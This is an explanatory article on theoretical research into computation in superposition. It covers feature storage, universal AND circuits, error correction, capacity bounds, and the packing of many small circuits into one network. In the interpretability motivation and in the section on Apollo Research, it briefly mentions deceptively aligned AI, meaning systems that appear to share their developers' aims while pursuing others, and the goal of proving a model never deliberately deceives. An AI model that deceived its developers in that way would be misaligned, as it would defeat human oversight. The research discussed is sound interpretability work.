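# Apollo Research's theoretical work on computation in superposition

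## Storing features and computing with them

Computation in superposition is a proposed account of how an artificial neural network could carry out more separate computations than it has neurons. It builds on superposition, the older idea that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In two works from 2024, researchers tried to give computation in superposition a mathematical basis by extending a fairly well understood theory of how networks store information to cover how they compute. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied Boolean logic in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) then studied how to pack many small networks into one large one in *Circuits in Superposition*.

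### Layers, neurons and features

A simple neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias. Most of this literature uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with input x therefore computes a = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the weight matrix and b is the list of biases. Each entry of a is the output of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. A layer with D neurons has width D, and its activation vector is a point in D-dimensional space.

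A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If the features have values f₁, …, f_m and directions φ₁, …, φ_m, the activation vector is the sum f₁φ₁ + … + f_mφ_m. To read off a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defends the assumption partly by arguing that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, which makes directions the natural format for it. The assumption probably does not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and that some concepts take up several dimensions.

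Listing a network's neurons sometimes comes close to listing its features, but often a single neuron responds to several features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the history in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

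In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) offered the superposition hypothesis to explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. If a network has more features than neurons, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, because a D-dimensional space has at most D mutually perpendicular directions. They can be nearly perpendicular, but many will then have some component along any given neuron, so that neuron will respond to a mix of these features.

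Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis, however. If two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and the two features still occupy two dimensions. Mixed responses in single neurons therefore do not show whether feature directions overlap or whether the features can still be read back. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition has to be a claim about those two properties.

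### Why sparse features are cheap to store

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both features, with ReLU(h) giving the first and ReLU(−h) the second. Both readings are right unless both features are active, when they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is active. That happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². If the first feature instead gets the whole dimension and the second is always reported as 0, the expected squared error is p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

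The ReLU matters a great deal here. Shi and colleagues, whose example this is, show that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

With many features and dimensions, the same trade-off appears as interference, the error that active features cause in the readings of other features. If every direction has length 1, the dot product of the activation vector with φ₁ is f₁ plus the sum of f_j(φ₁·φ_j) over all other features. Only active features contribute to this sum, each in proportion to its overlap with φ₁.

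If the feature directions are random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√D. The squares of a unit vector's D coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry its squared component along any fixed direction averages 1/D. Overlaps are as often negative as positive, so the contributions of s active features add up like the steps of a random walk, which gives a typical error of about √s times 1/√D, or √(s/D). For D = 1,000 and s = 10, this is 0.1. The reading is near 1 for a present feature and near 0 for an absent one, so a cut-off at one half is about five typical errors away from either.

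The number of stored features, m, does not appear in this estimate. A layer of 1,000 neurons could hold 100,000 features and the typical noise would still be 0.1 if only ten were active at once. If one per cent of them were active, s would be 1,000 and the noise would be as large as the signal. The noise stays low mainly because of sparsity, the condition that few features are active on any one input.

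Arranging the vectors more cleverly than at random doesn't reduce their overlap much on average. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound for m unit vectors in D dimensions: the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors, are at least m(m − D)/D. When m is much larger than D, this makes the minimum average over the m(m − 1) pairs approximately 1/D, which random directions already achieve.

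The worst-case overlap increases with m, because among many pairs some will overlap more than is typical. It increases slowly, so for any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that stay within the limit can grow exponentially with D.

Small pairwise overlaps don't quite guarantee that sums of features are readable. For example, if three features have directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, a ReLU can read any single active feature exactly, but all three cancel to zero when they are equally active. The survey reports a result by Garg and colleagues, who proved that a width of order s² log m/ε² is enough for one linear map to read every combination of at most s active features, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error ε. This width grows with the square of the number of active features but only with the logarithm of m, the number of features stored.

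Theorists often leave out such logarithms by writing Õ(g), which means "grows no faster than g, up to constants and powers of log g". The omitted factors can be large. For a million features, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and its fourth power is about 160,000.

### What the 2022 toy models showed

This arithmetic doesn't show that training produces superposition. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether it does on networks small enough to inspect completely, using synthetic data whose features they chose. Each network was trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then recover the list by applying the transpose of W, a bias and a ReLU. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalised the squared error, weighting some features more heavily.

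With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when all the features were always active. When the features were sparse, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap. For five equally important features, each active five per cent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. In a larger run, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension for each learned feature over a wide range of sparsities. It paired features in exactly opposite directions, as in the f₁ − f₂ code above.

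A version of the model without the final ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions and discarded the rest. The ReLU lets the model store more features than dimensions because it turns negative interference on an inactive feature into zero. A slightly negative bias can do the same for small positive interference, though it also shrinks the true values a little.

Elhage and colleagues conjectured from these results that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. But a larger network computes as well as stores, and the toy networks had so far only compressed their input and recovered it. So the same paper also tests computation, by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. This takes two ReLU neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). 100 features would need 200 neurons, but the researchers gave the network only 40. Each neuron served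 a single feature when the features were dense. When they were sparse enough, neurons served mixtures of features, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

They also traced part of the mechanism. In one recurring pattern, a neuron takes in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, and passes its output to the two results with weights ½ and 2. Each feature's path to its own result has strength 1 (2 × ½ and ½ × 2), but the first feature disturbs the second result with strength 4, while the second disturbs the first with strength only ¼. This concentrates the interference in the second result, where another neuron pushes the result down whenever the large disturbance would raise it, and the final ReLU clips what is left.

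This is real computation with shared neurons, but it is limited. The input and output each had 100 separate entries, one per feature, and only the layer between them was narrow. Inside a deep network, the layers before and after are narrow too, so the features would already overlap in the input and the results would have to overlap in the output. The absolute value also acts on one feature at a time, whereas most interesting computation combines several. The experiment also could not measure how much extra computation superposition made possible, because the researchers induced superposition by making the features sparser. This changes the task, so the errors before and after are not comparable.

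Hänni and colleagues object that earlier models of superposition either involved almost no computation or did some of it outside superposition. Bushnaq and Mendel likewise say the toy model showed how to compress variables and read them out again, but not how to compute on them "in their native format".

A fuller account would follow a signal through a whole layer. The layer takes in superposed features, with a disturbance of about √(s/D) already in each reading. It passes them through neurons that each serve many purposes, which adds errors of its own. It then must write its results along overlapping directions, accurately enough for the next layer to repeat the process. *Computation in superposition* here means performing more distinct computations on superposed features than the network has neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the sequel to Bushnaq and Mendel's post, also requires this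 to hold across several layers. This is demanding because an error that is tolerable after one layer may become too large after ten.

### Why it matters for reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithms from its weights and activations. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features for safety reasons. With such a list, researchers might be able to show that a model will never deliberately deceive, rather than merely fail to catch it deceiving. They saw a difficulty with the simplest version of this plan, because any model that represents the world well will have features for unsavoury things, including deception, and the presence of those features alone is no cause for alarm. The useful claim would be that those features play no part in certain circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out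 one task. A list of features cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the network's computation.

By 2024, sparse dictionary learning was a standard tool for finding features. It looks for a large set of directions from which any one activation vector can be rebuilt using only a few. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) notes that the tool has practical and theoretical limitations, and that finding features does not immediately reveal how the network's parameters compute them. Apollo's interpretability team was then working on a method for splitting the parameters themselves into simple parts, and Bushnaq and Mendel's post grew out of discussions about the assumptions that method needed.

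A theory of computation in superposition should show what such a method needs to look for. If a network spreads one computation over many neurons, and each of those neurons serves many other computations, the weights of any single neuron will look like fragments of unrelated computations. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of a toy model, similarly argues that circuits can seem hopelessly mixed together without such an understanding, and that a good theory would make it possible to build tools for analysing them. Hänni and colleagues argue that real networks probably do compute this way, insofar as training rewards them for learning as many circuits as possible, but toy models cannot establish that training does this.

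### The researchers

Apollo Research is best known for evaluating AI systems. In December 2024, when it was eighteen months old, it described itself as an evaluation organisation concerned with deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing different ones. It had just tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, led its interpretability team, which worked alongside the evaluators. By June 2025, when Filan interviewed him for a podcast (*41*, 2025), Sharkey had left for the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo has since concentrated on evaluating and monitoring AI systems for covert misbehaviour. In November 2026 it announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

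The theory is only partly Apollo's. The Boolean paper has four authors, and only Jake Mendel is listed under Apollo. Kaarel Hänni is listed under Cadenza Labs and Caltech, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan have no listed affiliation. Lucius Bushnaq and Mendel state in their post that they did the work at Apollo, and they thank Hänni, Vaintrob and Chan for the earlier research that the post "builds on heavily".

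## 2024: Boolean logic with more features than neurons

Early in 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni published a forum post that proposed a test case for computation in superposition. In this task, which they called universal AND, a network stores m Boolean features, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and must compute the AND of every pair at once with as few neurons as possible. They showed that one layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs if only a few features are active at a time.

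One commenter, a self-described vocal critic of the concept of superposition, wrote that the post had changed their mind. They had thought ordinary linear algebra described the storage of sparse variables just as well as superposition did, but that would not hold for general computation on those variables.

The post did not show how to run many such layers in sequence, because errors grew from each layer to the next. Lawrence Chan then joined the three, and their August 2024 paper added a proof for deep networks.

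### When has a layer computed a feature?

The usual test is linear separability. A feature passes if there is some direction along which every activation vector with the feature scores higher than every activation vector without it. Hänni and colleagues ask for more. They call a set of features ε-linearly represented if each feature f_k has a readout vector r_k such that

|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every input x,

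where a(x) is the layer's activation vector and the readout may include a constant. Every reading is then within ε of the true 0 or 1. The 2022 toy models asked only for a small average error after a ReLU.

Later layers depend on the gap between the readings for 0 and those for 1. If two readings are each within ε of the truth, then ReLU(reading₁ + reading₂ − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. Linear separability doesn't guarantee this gap. In the paper's example, the activations fill a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is true when x₁ is positive and feature 2 is true when x₂ is positive, so both are linearly separable. But the nearby points (0.001, 0.5) and (−0.001, 0.5) have different values of the AND, and other such pairs are arbitrarily close together. A layer can stretch the distance between two points only by a bounded factor, so no layer can output something near 1 for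 every true case and near 0 for every false one.

Hänni and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this example, that no layer can make the AND even linearly separable, but this is wrong. One layer of three neurons is enough to compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and is positive exactly when both features are true. The gap is still missing, however, and that is enough to support the stricter definition.

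### Universal AND with random subsets

The naive solution gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For m features, the solution takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or about 50 million when m is 10,000.

The smaller network gives each neuron a random subset of the inputs, all with weight 1, and a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs zero unless at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

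Suppose that twenty neurons contain both A and B, and that one of the twenty also contains C. If only A and B are active, all twenty neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are active but B is not, nineteen neurons receive one active input and output 0, while the neuron containing C receives two and outputs 1. The average is 0.05 when it should be 0. A readout that used only the neuron containing C would give 1, which would wrongly indicate that A AND B is true. If all three features are active, the average is 1.05.

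Averaging dilutes the interference here but cannot cancel it, because the interference is never negative. Dilution works because few of the neurons that contain a given pair of features also contain a given third. In the paper's construction, each neuron includes each input with probability p = (log m)²/√D. A pair then shares about p²D = (log m)⁴ neurons, however wide the layer is. A third feature appears in a fraction p of these, and p shrinks as the layer widens. When one or both members of the pair are active, each additional active feature adds an error of roughly p to the reading. When neither is active, a neuron outputs something only if its subset contains at least two other active features, so the error is even smaller.

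From this, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of Õ(1/ε²) is enough for a fixed number of active features. The width grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m².

That power matters at realistic sizes. The width in the proof is of order (log m)⁸/ε². If the unstated constants and ε are set to 1 and the logarithms are natural, 10,000 features require about 52 million neurons, slightly more than the naive network. A million features require 1.3 billion, against 500 billion for the naive network. But an error of 1 would make a reading useless, and reducing ε to 0.1 multiplies both of the proof's widths by 100. The stated width is, however, larger than the proof's own estimates of the interference require. Those estimates come to about (log m)²/√D, which would require only (log m)⁴/ε² neurons, or about 720,000 for 10,000 features with ε = 0.1 and constants of 1.

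### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far each input has had its own entry in the input vector. When the features are in superposition instead, Hänni and colleagues first read each one with its readout vector and then apply the random subsets. Both steps are matrix multiplications, so a single weight matrix can combine them.

Noise limits how many features the layer can handle. For a fixed number of active features, each reading has a typical error of about 1/√D. A neuron connected to pm features adds up pm such errors with random signs, for a total of about √(pm/D). But p cannot fall much below 1/√D, or some pairs would share no neurons. With p near that minimum, and leaving out logarithms, the noise in each neuron is about √(m/D^1.5). This stays below 1 only if m is below D^1.5, so the width must be at least about m^(2/3).

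This is the figure in the paper's abstract, but the corresponding theorem in the main text has Õ(√m). The appendix derives √m from a more general result about computing a chosen list of ANDs. By the same noise argument, that result should allow only about D^1.5 ANDs in a layer of width D. All pairs of m features would then fit only if m were below roughly D^(3/4), which is fewer features than neurons, so the derivation does not seem to work. However, another result in the same paper shows that networks of width √m do exist.

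That result concerns random networks, such as a layer with no biases and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The readout for the AND of two features adds the outputs of the neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales. If both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the rest. The inputs to the same-sign neurons are therefore more spread out, and since ReLU keeps only the positive side, their average output is higher. If either feature is inactive, its weights don't affect any output, so the plus and minus signs in the readout are random relative to the outputs and the sum averages to zero.

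Hänni and colleagues prove that this works with an error of about 1/√D, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition and m is any fixed power of D. They take this as some evidence that trained networks could use universal AND, since the ANDs are already available at initialisation and training would only have to find the readouts. The proof does not show that training makes use of these ANDs.

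### Error correction and deep circuits

When AND layers are stacked to compute more complex functions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper therefore alternates AND layers with error-correction layers, which take in a set of noisy features and return the same features with less noise.

An error-correction layer reads every feature and writes it to a random set of about √(D/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. It then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. The basic step is 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which is flat at 0 up to one third, rises to 1 at two thirds, and stays there. Any noise smaller than one third therefore disappears. Some error remains where several active features land on the same neuron and where the new feature directions overlap, but it is only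 about √(s/D) in each reading, up to logarithmic factors.

The noise in each neuron again has to stay small enough to round away, which again limits the number of features to about D^1.5. Error correction also cannot make the readings exact. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof that when features far outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can have a worst-case error much below 1/√D. The correction layer can return the error to about that level, so the next AND layer starts with about the same error as the last one did.

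The main theorem applies to Boolean circuits made of layers of m gates, where each gate has at most two inputs and at most s gates output 1 in any layer. The other gates can be computed from AND by addition and subtraction, since x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y), and x XOR y (exclusive or, true when exactly one input is true) equals x + y − 2(x AND y). For a circuit with L layers, where L can be any fixed power of m, there is a network with 2L layers and width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) that keeps the features in superposition throughout and gives the right outputs on all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs.

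### Lessons for interpretability, and limits

Researchers often look for a concept in a network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. The random-network result shows that a probe can detect a concept the network doesn't use, because a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, including those that nothing later in the network uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks found that probes could recover the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. They add that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders, the most common form of sparse dictionary learning, may also play no part in the model's computation.

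The other lesson is that a network that corrects errors should hardly react to small changes in its activations, but should react sharply once a change is too large to correct. Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They found plateaus around its activation vectors, regions where the output barely changed. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism, which seems right, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition.

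They acknowledged that the model's features are all Boolean, whereas real networks probably also represent quantities with many possible values. (Bushnaq and Mendel's packing of small networks, published that October, does not require Boolean features.) The model also needs sparse features, and they thought it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. They added that ε-linear representation might be the wrong definition, and that the whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

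### How much computation can fit?

The paper gives constructions but does not prove that better ones are impossible. At about the same time, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, computer scientists at MIT and Red Hat, proved limits in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). They consider networks that compute a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, in a given order, and show that such a network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. Storage capacity, by contrast, grows exponentially with width.

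The proof is a counting argument. If a network with a fixed architecture can compute any of N functions by changing only its parameters, each function needs different parameters, and most need at least log₂ N bits. A list of m′ ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, each giving a different function, and log₂(m′!) is about m′ log m′. This gives the bound on parameters if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so the bound on neurons is roughly the square root of the bound on parameters. A version of the argument still holds if the network gets a constant fraction of the inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half.

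Universal AND seems to break this limit, because it computes about m²/2 ANDs with a width that grows only as a power of log m. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the forum post's algorithm beats their bound and attribute this to its inputs and outputs not being in superposition. But they also point out that their lower bound holds regardless of how the inputs and outputs are stored, so the lack of superposition there cannot be the whole explanation.

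A better explanation follows from another of their remarks, that the bound applies to most functions in a large class and not to any particular function. Universal AND is one fixed function. It computes every pair, so its parameters need not specify which pairs to compute. The version of the bound for unordered lists shows this, because only one list contains every pair, and log₂ 1 is zero. The pairs have to be specified later, when the network selects particular ANDs to pass on, and the bound then applies to the weights that select them.

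Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. It computes any list of m′ ANDs using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. A layer of width D can therefore handle nearly D² features, compared with D^1.5 for Hänni and colleagues.

The gap comes from q, the number of neurons each feature occupies. If we ignore logarithms and the number of active features, each neuron collects readings of about mq/D features, each with a typical error of 1/√D, so its total noise is about √(mq)/D. This is small enough to remove as long as m is below D²/q. A smaller q therefore leaves room for more features, but it makes readings less reliable, because two features that share a neuron disturb each other's readings by 1/q. Hänni and colleagues want every reading to be accurate to about 1/√D, so they need q to be about √D, which gives a capacity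 of about D^1.5. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage, setting small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. A reading then only has to fall on the right side of one half, so q can be as small as log m, and the capacity is nearly D². Borobia and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, noting that linear readout can never recover the values of superposed features exactly, but a threshold can recover exactly which of them are active.

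Adler and Shavit pack features more densely, but the width their general construction requires grows exponentially with the number of active features, while in the paper by Hänni and colleagues it grows only as the square of that number. Adler and Shavit also need different methods for features that appear in many ANDs and features that appear in few.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) replaced such orders of magnitude with exact constants for reading all pairwise ANDs from a random code. When s is small enough relative to m, the required width is 16, 8, 4 or 2 times s log m. The constant depends on whether the expected number of errors must tend to zero or a high probability of no errors is enough, and on whether the bias is fixed at the midpoint or optimised. These thresholds cover only the width of the stored vector and assume a separate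 readout unit for every AND, so they leave out whatever is needed to pass the results on in superposition.

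## October 2024 to December 2025: many small networks in one

In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel extended the approach from single AND gates to whole neural networks, each with its own task. They embed T small networks, or circuits, of n parameters each in one large network. Only z of the circuits are active at a time, meaning that they receive a non-zero input. They concluded that the large network needs Õ(zTn) parameters.

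If this is right, capacity depends on the number of weights in the large network, not neurons. Suppose each circuit is d neurons wide and the large network is D neurons wide. If the circuits share no neurons, D/d of them fit. But a layer of the large network has about D² weights, and each circuit uses about d² per layer, so by the new formula about D²/(zd²) circuits fit. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and one active circuit (z = 1), that is 62,500 circuits instead of 250, ignoring constants and logarithms.

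Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any other construction could do much better, because the parameters need enough bits to specify every operation. Adler and Shavit's bound for ANDs holds for the same reason.

### How the packing works

The large network in *Circuits in Superposition* is a residual network, whose layers share a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, passes what it reads through its neurons, and adds the result back. The small circuits have the same structure. The post allows the stream and the neuron layers to have different widths, but the argument is the same if both widths are D in the large network and d in each circuit.

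Each circuit gets a random d-dimensional subspace of the stream for its activations. The subspaces have Td dimensions in total, far more than the stream's D, so they overlap slightly, as superposed feature directions do.

To run one layer of every circuit at once, the large network projects the stream onto each circuit's subspace, applies that circuit's input weights, and passes the results through its neurons. If each circuit neuron ran on only one of the large network's neurons, two active circuits that shared a neuron would corrupt each other, so the construction copies each circuit neuron onto about log D neurons. For each circuit, it randomly divides the large layer into groups of d neurons and picks about log D groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the circuit's neurons. The network then averages the copies, applies the circuit's output weights, and writes the result back into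 the circuit's subspace.

One of the two sources of error is read-in interference, which comes from the overlapping subspaces. When a circuit reads its part of the stream, it also picks up a disturbance of about √(d/D) from each active circuit. Inactive circuits pick up these disturbances too, because their weights are still there. Each large neuron carries the weights of about (Td/D) log D circuits, so it collects z(Td/D) log D disturbances with random signs, which add up to about √(zTd² log D)/D. This total has to stay below the noise that the circuits can tolerate, which gives the limit of about D²/(zd²) circuits.

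Read-out interference comes from active circuits that share neurons. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, each small neuron has about seven copies, and there is about a 3 per cent chance that another active circuit uses a given copy. An error in one of the seven copies has a limited effect on their average. As D grows, each small neuron has more copies and collisions become rarer, so the chance that a sizeable fraction of the copies are wrong at once tends to zero. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore treated read-in interference as the error that limits capacity.

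A later circuit can take the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs, as long as each circuit is still rarely active. A reply under the post gives an example from the vision model InceptionV1, where detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs both feed a detector for dogs facing either way.

### Tentative implications for real networks

Bushnaq and Mendel drew several lessons for trained networks but said to take them with "a heavy pinch of salt". They had designed the construction to make proofs easy, and did not know whether real data are sparse in the way that would lead training to produce such circuits.

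One lesson is that there is no superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. This limits how many separate circuits a network's weights can be split into. In the construction, the large network's weights are a sum of one part per circuit.

Circuits also don't have to follow the network's layers. The construction lines up the layers of the small networks with those of the large one only for convenience. If the large network is deeper than the small ones, the copies of one small neuron could be spread over several layers, which the post calls cross-layer superposition. A researcher looking at the residual stream after any one of those layers might then see "a lot of half-computed nonsense".

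The third lesson is that computation in superposition does not require one-dimensional features. The packing construction needs only a subspace for each circuit, and the representations inside it can take any form, including curved or multidimensional ones. The circuits must be sparsely active, but the variables inside a circuit can all be active together.

### Noise that returns in the next layer

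Linda Linsefors, who later co-wrote the correction, commented under the post that the calculation held for one layer but that the embedding produced "too much compounding noise" over several layers.

An inactive circuit has no activations of its own, but its weights can still add error to active circuits. Suppose circuit A is active and circuit B is not. Some of A's signal leaks into the part of the activations that B reads. In the next layer, B's weights process this leak like any other input, and some of the result leaks back into A. This adds only about √(d/D) times the error in B, but almost T circuits are inactive, and their contributions add up like a random walk to √(Td/D) times the error in each.

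Td is the number of neurons per layer that the circuits would need if they shared none. Superposition is useful only if Td is larger than D, so √(Td/D) is greater than 1 and the error grows at every layer. With 62,500 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, the error would grow about sixteenfold per layer. The original equations include a term for error inherited from the previous layer, but the error analysis estimated only the new interference.

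### The repair

In June 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq published a new construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. It places the circuits directly on the neurons of an ordinary layered network, without a residual stream.

The new construction controls which neurons the circuits share. It divides a layer's D large neurons into d groups and assigns the first small neuron of every circuit to the first group, the second to the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never share a large neuron. Each small neuron gets S copies within its group. The construction spaces these copies evenly and chooses the spacings by their prime factors so that any two circuits have at most one large neuron in common.

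A reading averages the S copies, so one active circuit can disturb another by at most 1/S of its own signal. More copies therefore reduce the worst error that a few active circuits can cause, but not the typical error, because a circuit with more copies also shares neurons with more circuits.

The construction also reshuffles which neurons each circuit uses from layer to layer. Otherwise, the inactive circuits that had picked up the most noise from an active circuit would share neurons with it again in the next layer and pass the noise straight back to it. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this problem only when they implemented the construction in code.

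Most of the noise reduction comes from the flat part of the ReLU, below zero. The construction requires that a small amount of noise not push any neuron of an inactive circuit above zero. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly zero, which removes any noise that reached it. Noise can get through only on neurons that an active circuit is using, which are a small fraction of the layer.

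The error in an inactive circuit now stays at about √(zd/D) in every layer. Active circuits still receive noise from the inactive ones, multiplied by √(Td/D) as before, which makes √(zTd²/D²). But each layer adds a new batch of this size instead of multiplying the old one. If the batches are independent, their squares add, and the error in an active circuit at layer l is about

√((l − 1)zTd²/D²), for l of 2 or more.

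This is the typical error. For every circuit to work on every input, the largest error must be small too. There are roughly T^z possible combinations of active circuits, and the largest of N random errors is about √(2 log N) times the typical one, which adds a factor of about √(z log T). The limit on the number of circuits is therefore

T ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithms.

The conclusion that capacity grows with the number of weights still holds, but having several circuits active lowers the limit more than it did in the first post. Ten active circuits now reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

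Taken literally, the repaired construction would have very few neurons active on any given input, but in GPT-2 about 20 per cent of neurons are active. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that pairs of neurons that are both on can also remove noise, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat above 1 as well as below 0. They therefore don't predict that few neurons are active, but they tentatively predict that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through.

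### Why experiments with one layer miss the problem

The returning noise first appears in layer 2. Layer 1 has no earlier error to pass on, because the construction can place the inputs exactly where that layer needs them. Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that this looks like cheating, but a network in training can learn to do the same. From layer 2 onwards, the inputs are the results of earlier computation and contain noise.

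A toy model with a single layer of computation, like the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, therefore never has to suppress this noise, and its solution may not work in a deeper network. *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggests adding noise to the inputs as a simple substitute for more layers. When Linsefors tried this, each circuit connected to only a few neurons, which had not happened without the noise. That fits the prediction, but Linsefors called the evidence very preliminary. The training penalised squared error, which does little to keep circuits apart, and some circuits overlapped completely.

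### The test with rotations

*Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) implemented the construction with weights set by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector once per layer by its own randomly chosen angle if a Boolean "on-indicator" is 1.

The researchers had first tried plain rotations, but these do not meet the noise condition, because rotation preserves the size of a small error instead of reducing it to zero. The conditional version uses four neurons per circuit. Two compute the rotated vector and have a bias of −1, which keeps them at zero unless the indicator is on. The other two pass the indicator α to the next layer through the step function ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5). This is 0 when α is below 0.25 and 1 when it is above 0.75, so it removes any error smaller than 0.25.

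Even these simple circuits violated one of the repaired construction's assumptions, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The circuits all handle their indicators the same way, so their weights are partly identical. The researchers separated the average weights from each circuit's deviations and embedded the two parts differently. They also found that the theory had always needed another assumption, that an active circuit does not amplify the errors it receives.

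The main test used D = 1,000, d = 4 and T = 557, with six copies of each small neuron. The allocation method could not place more than 557 circuits with that many copies. Without sharing neurons, the circuits would have needed 2,228 per layer.

The correct output of an active circuit is a vector of length 1, so always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The average circuit beat this baseline for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. Worst-case results were weaker. With one active circuit, all 557 circuits beat the baseline for two rotations, and with two active circuits, they all beat it for only one rotation. With three, at least one circuit failed to beat it on some input at the first rotation.

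The theory predicted the errors well while they were small, but they then grew much faster than it predicted. With one active circuit, the post's formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error had reached at least 1 by then. The researchers attribute this to the formula's assumption that idle neurons stay off. Once the noise is large enough to switch some of them on, they let more noise through, which switches on more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure" and trace its start to the indicators of inactive circuits.

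An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit has an error of about 1/6 in its indicator, which the step function removes. If it shares different neurons with two active circuits, the error is about 1/3, which is too large for the step function to remove. With 557 circuits and two of them active, about ten inactive circuits should have this larger error in the first layer.

The test placed 557 circuits in a network that would fit 250 without superposition, and they worked for only a few layers. The idealised limit is 62,500, more than a hundred times higher than 557. In a comment on the rotations post, Linsefors wrote that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At D = 1,000 and d = 4, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that fit without superposition. Linsefors acknowledged that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

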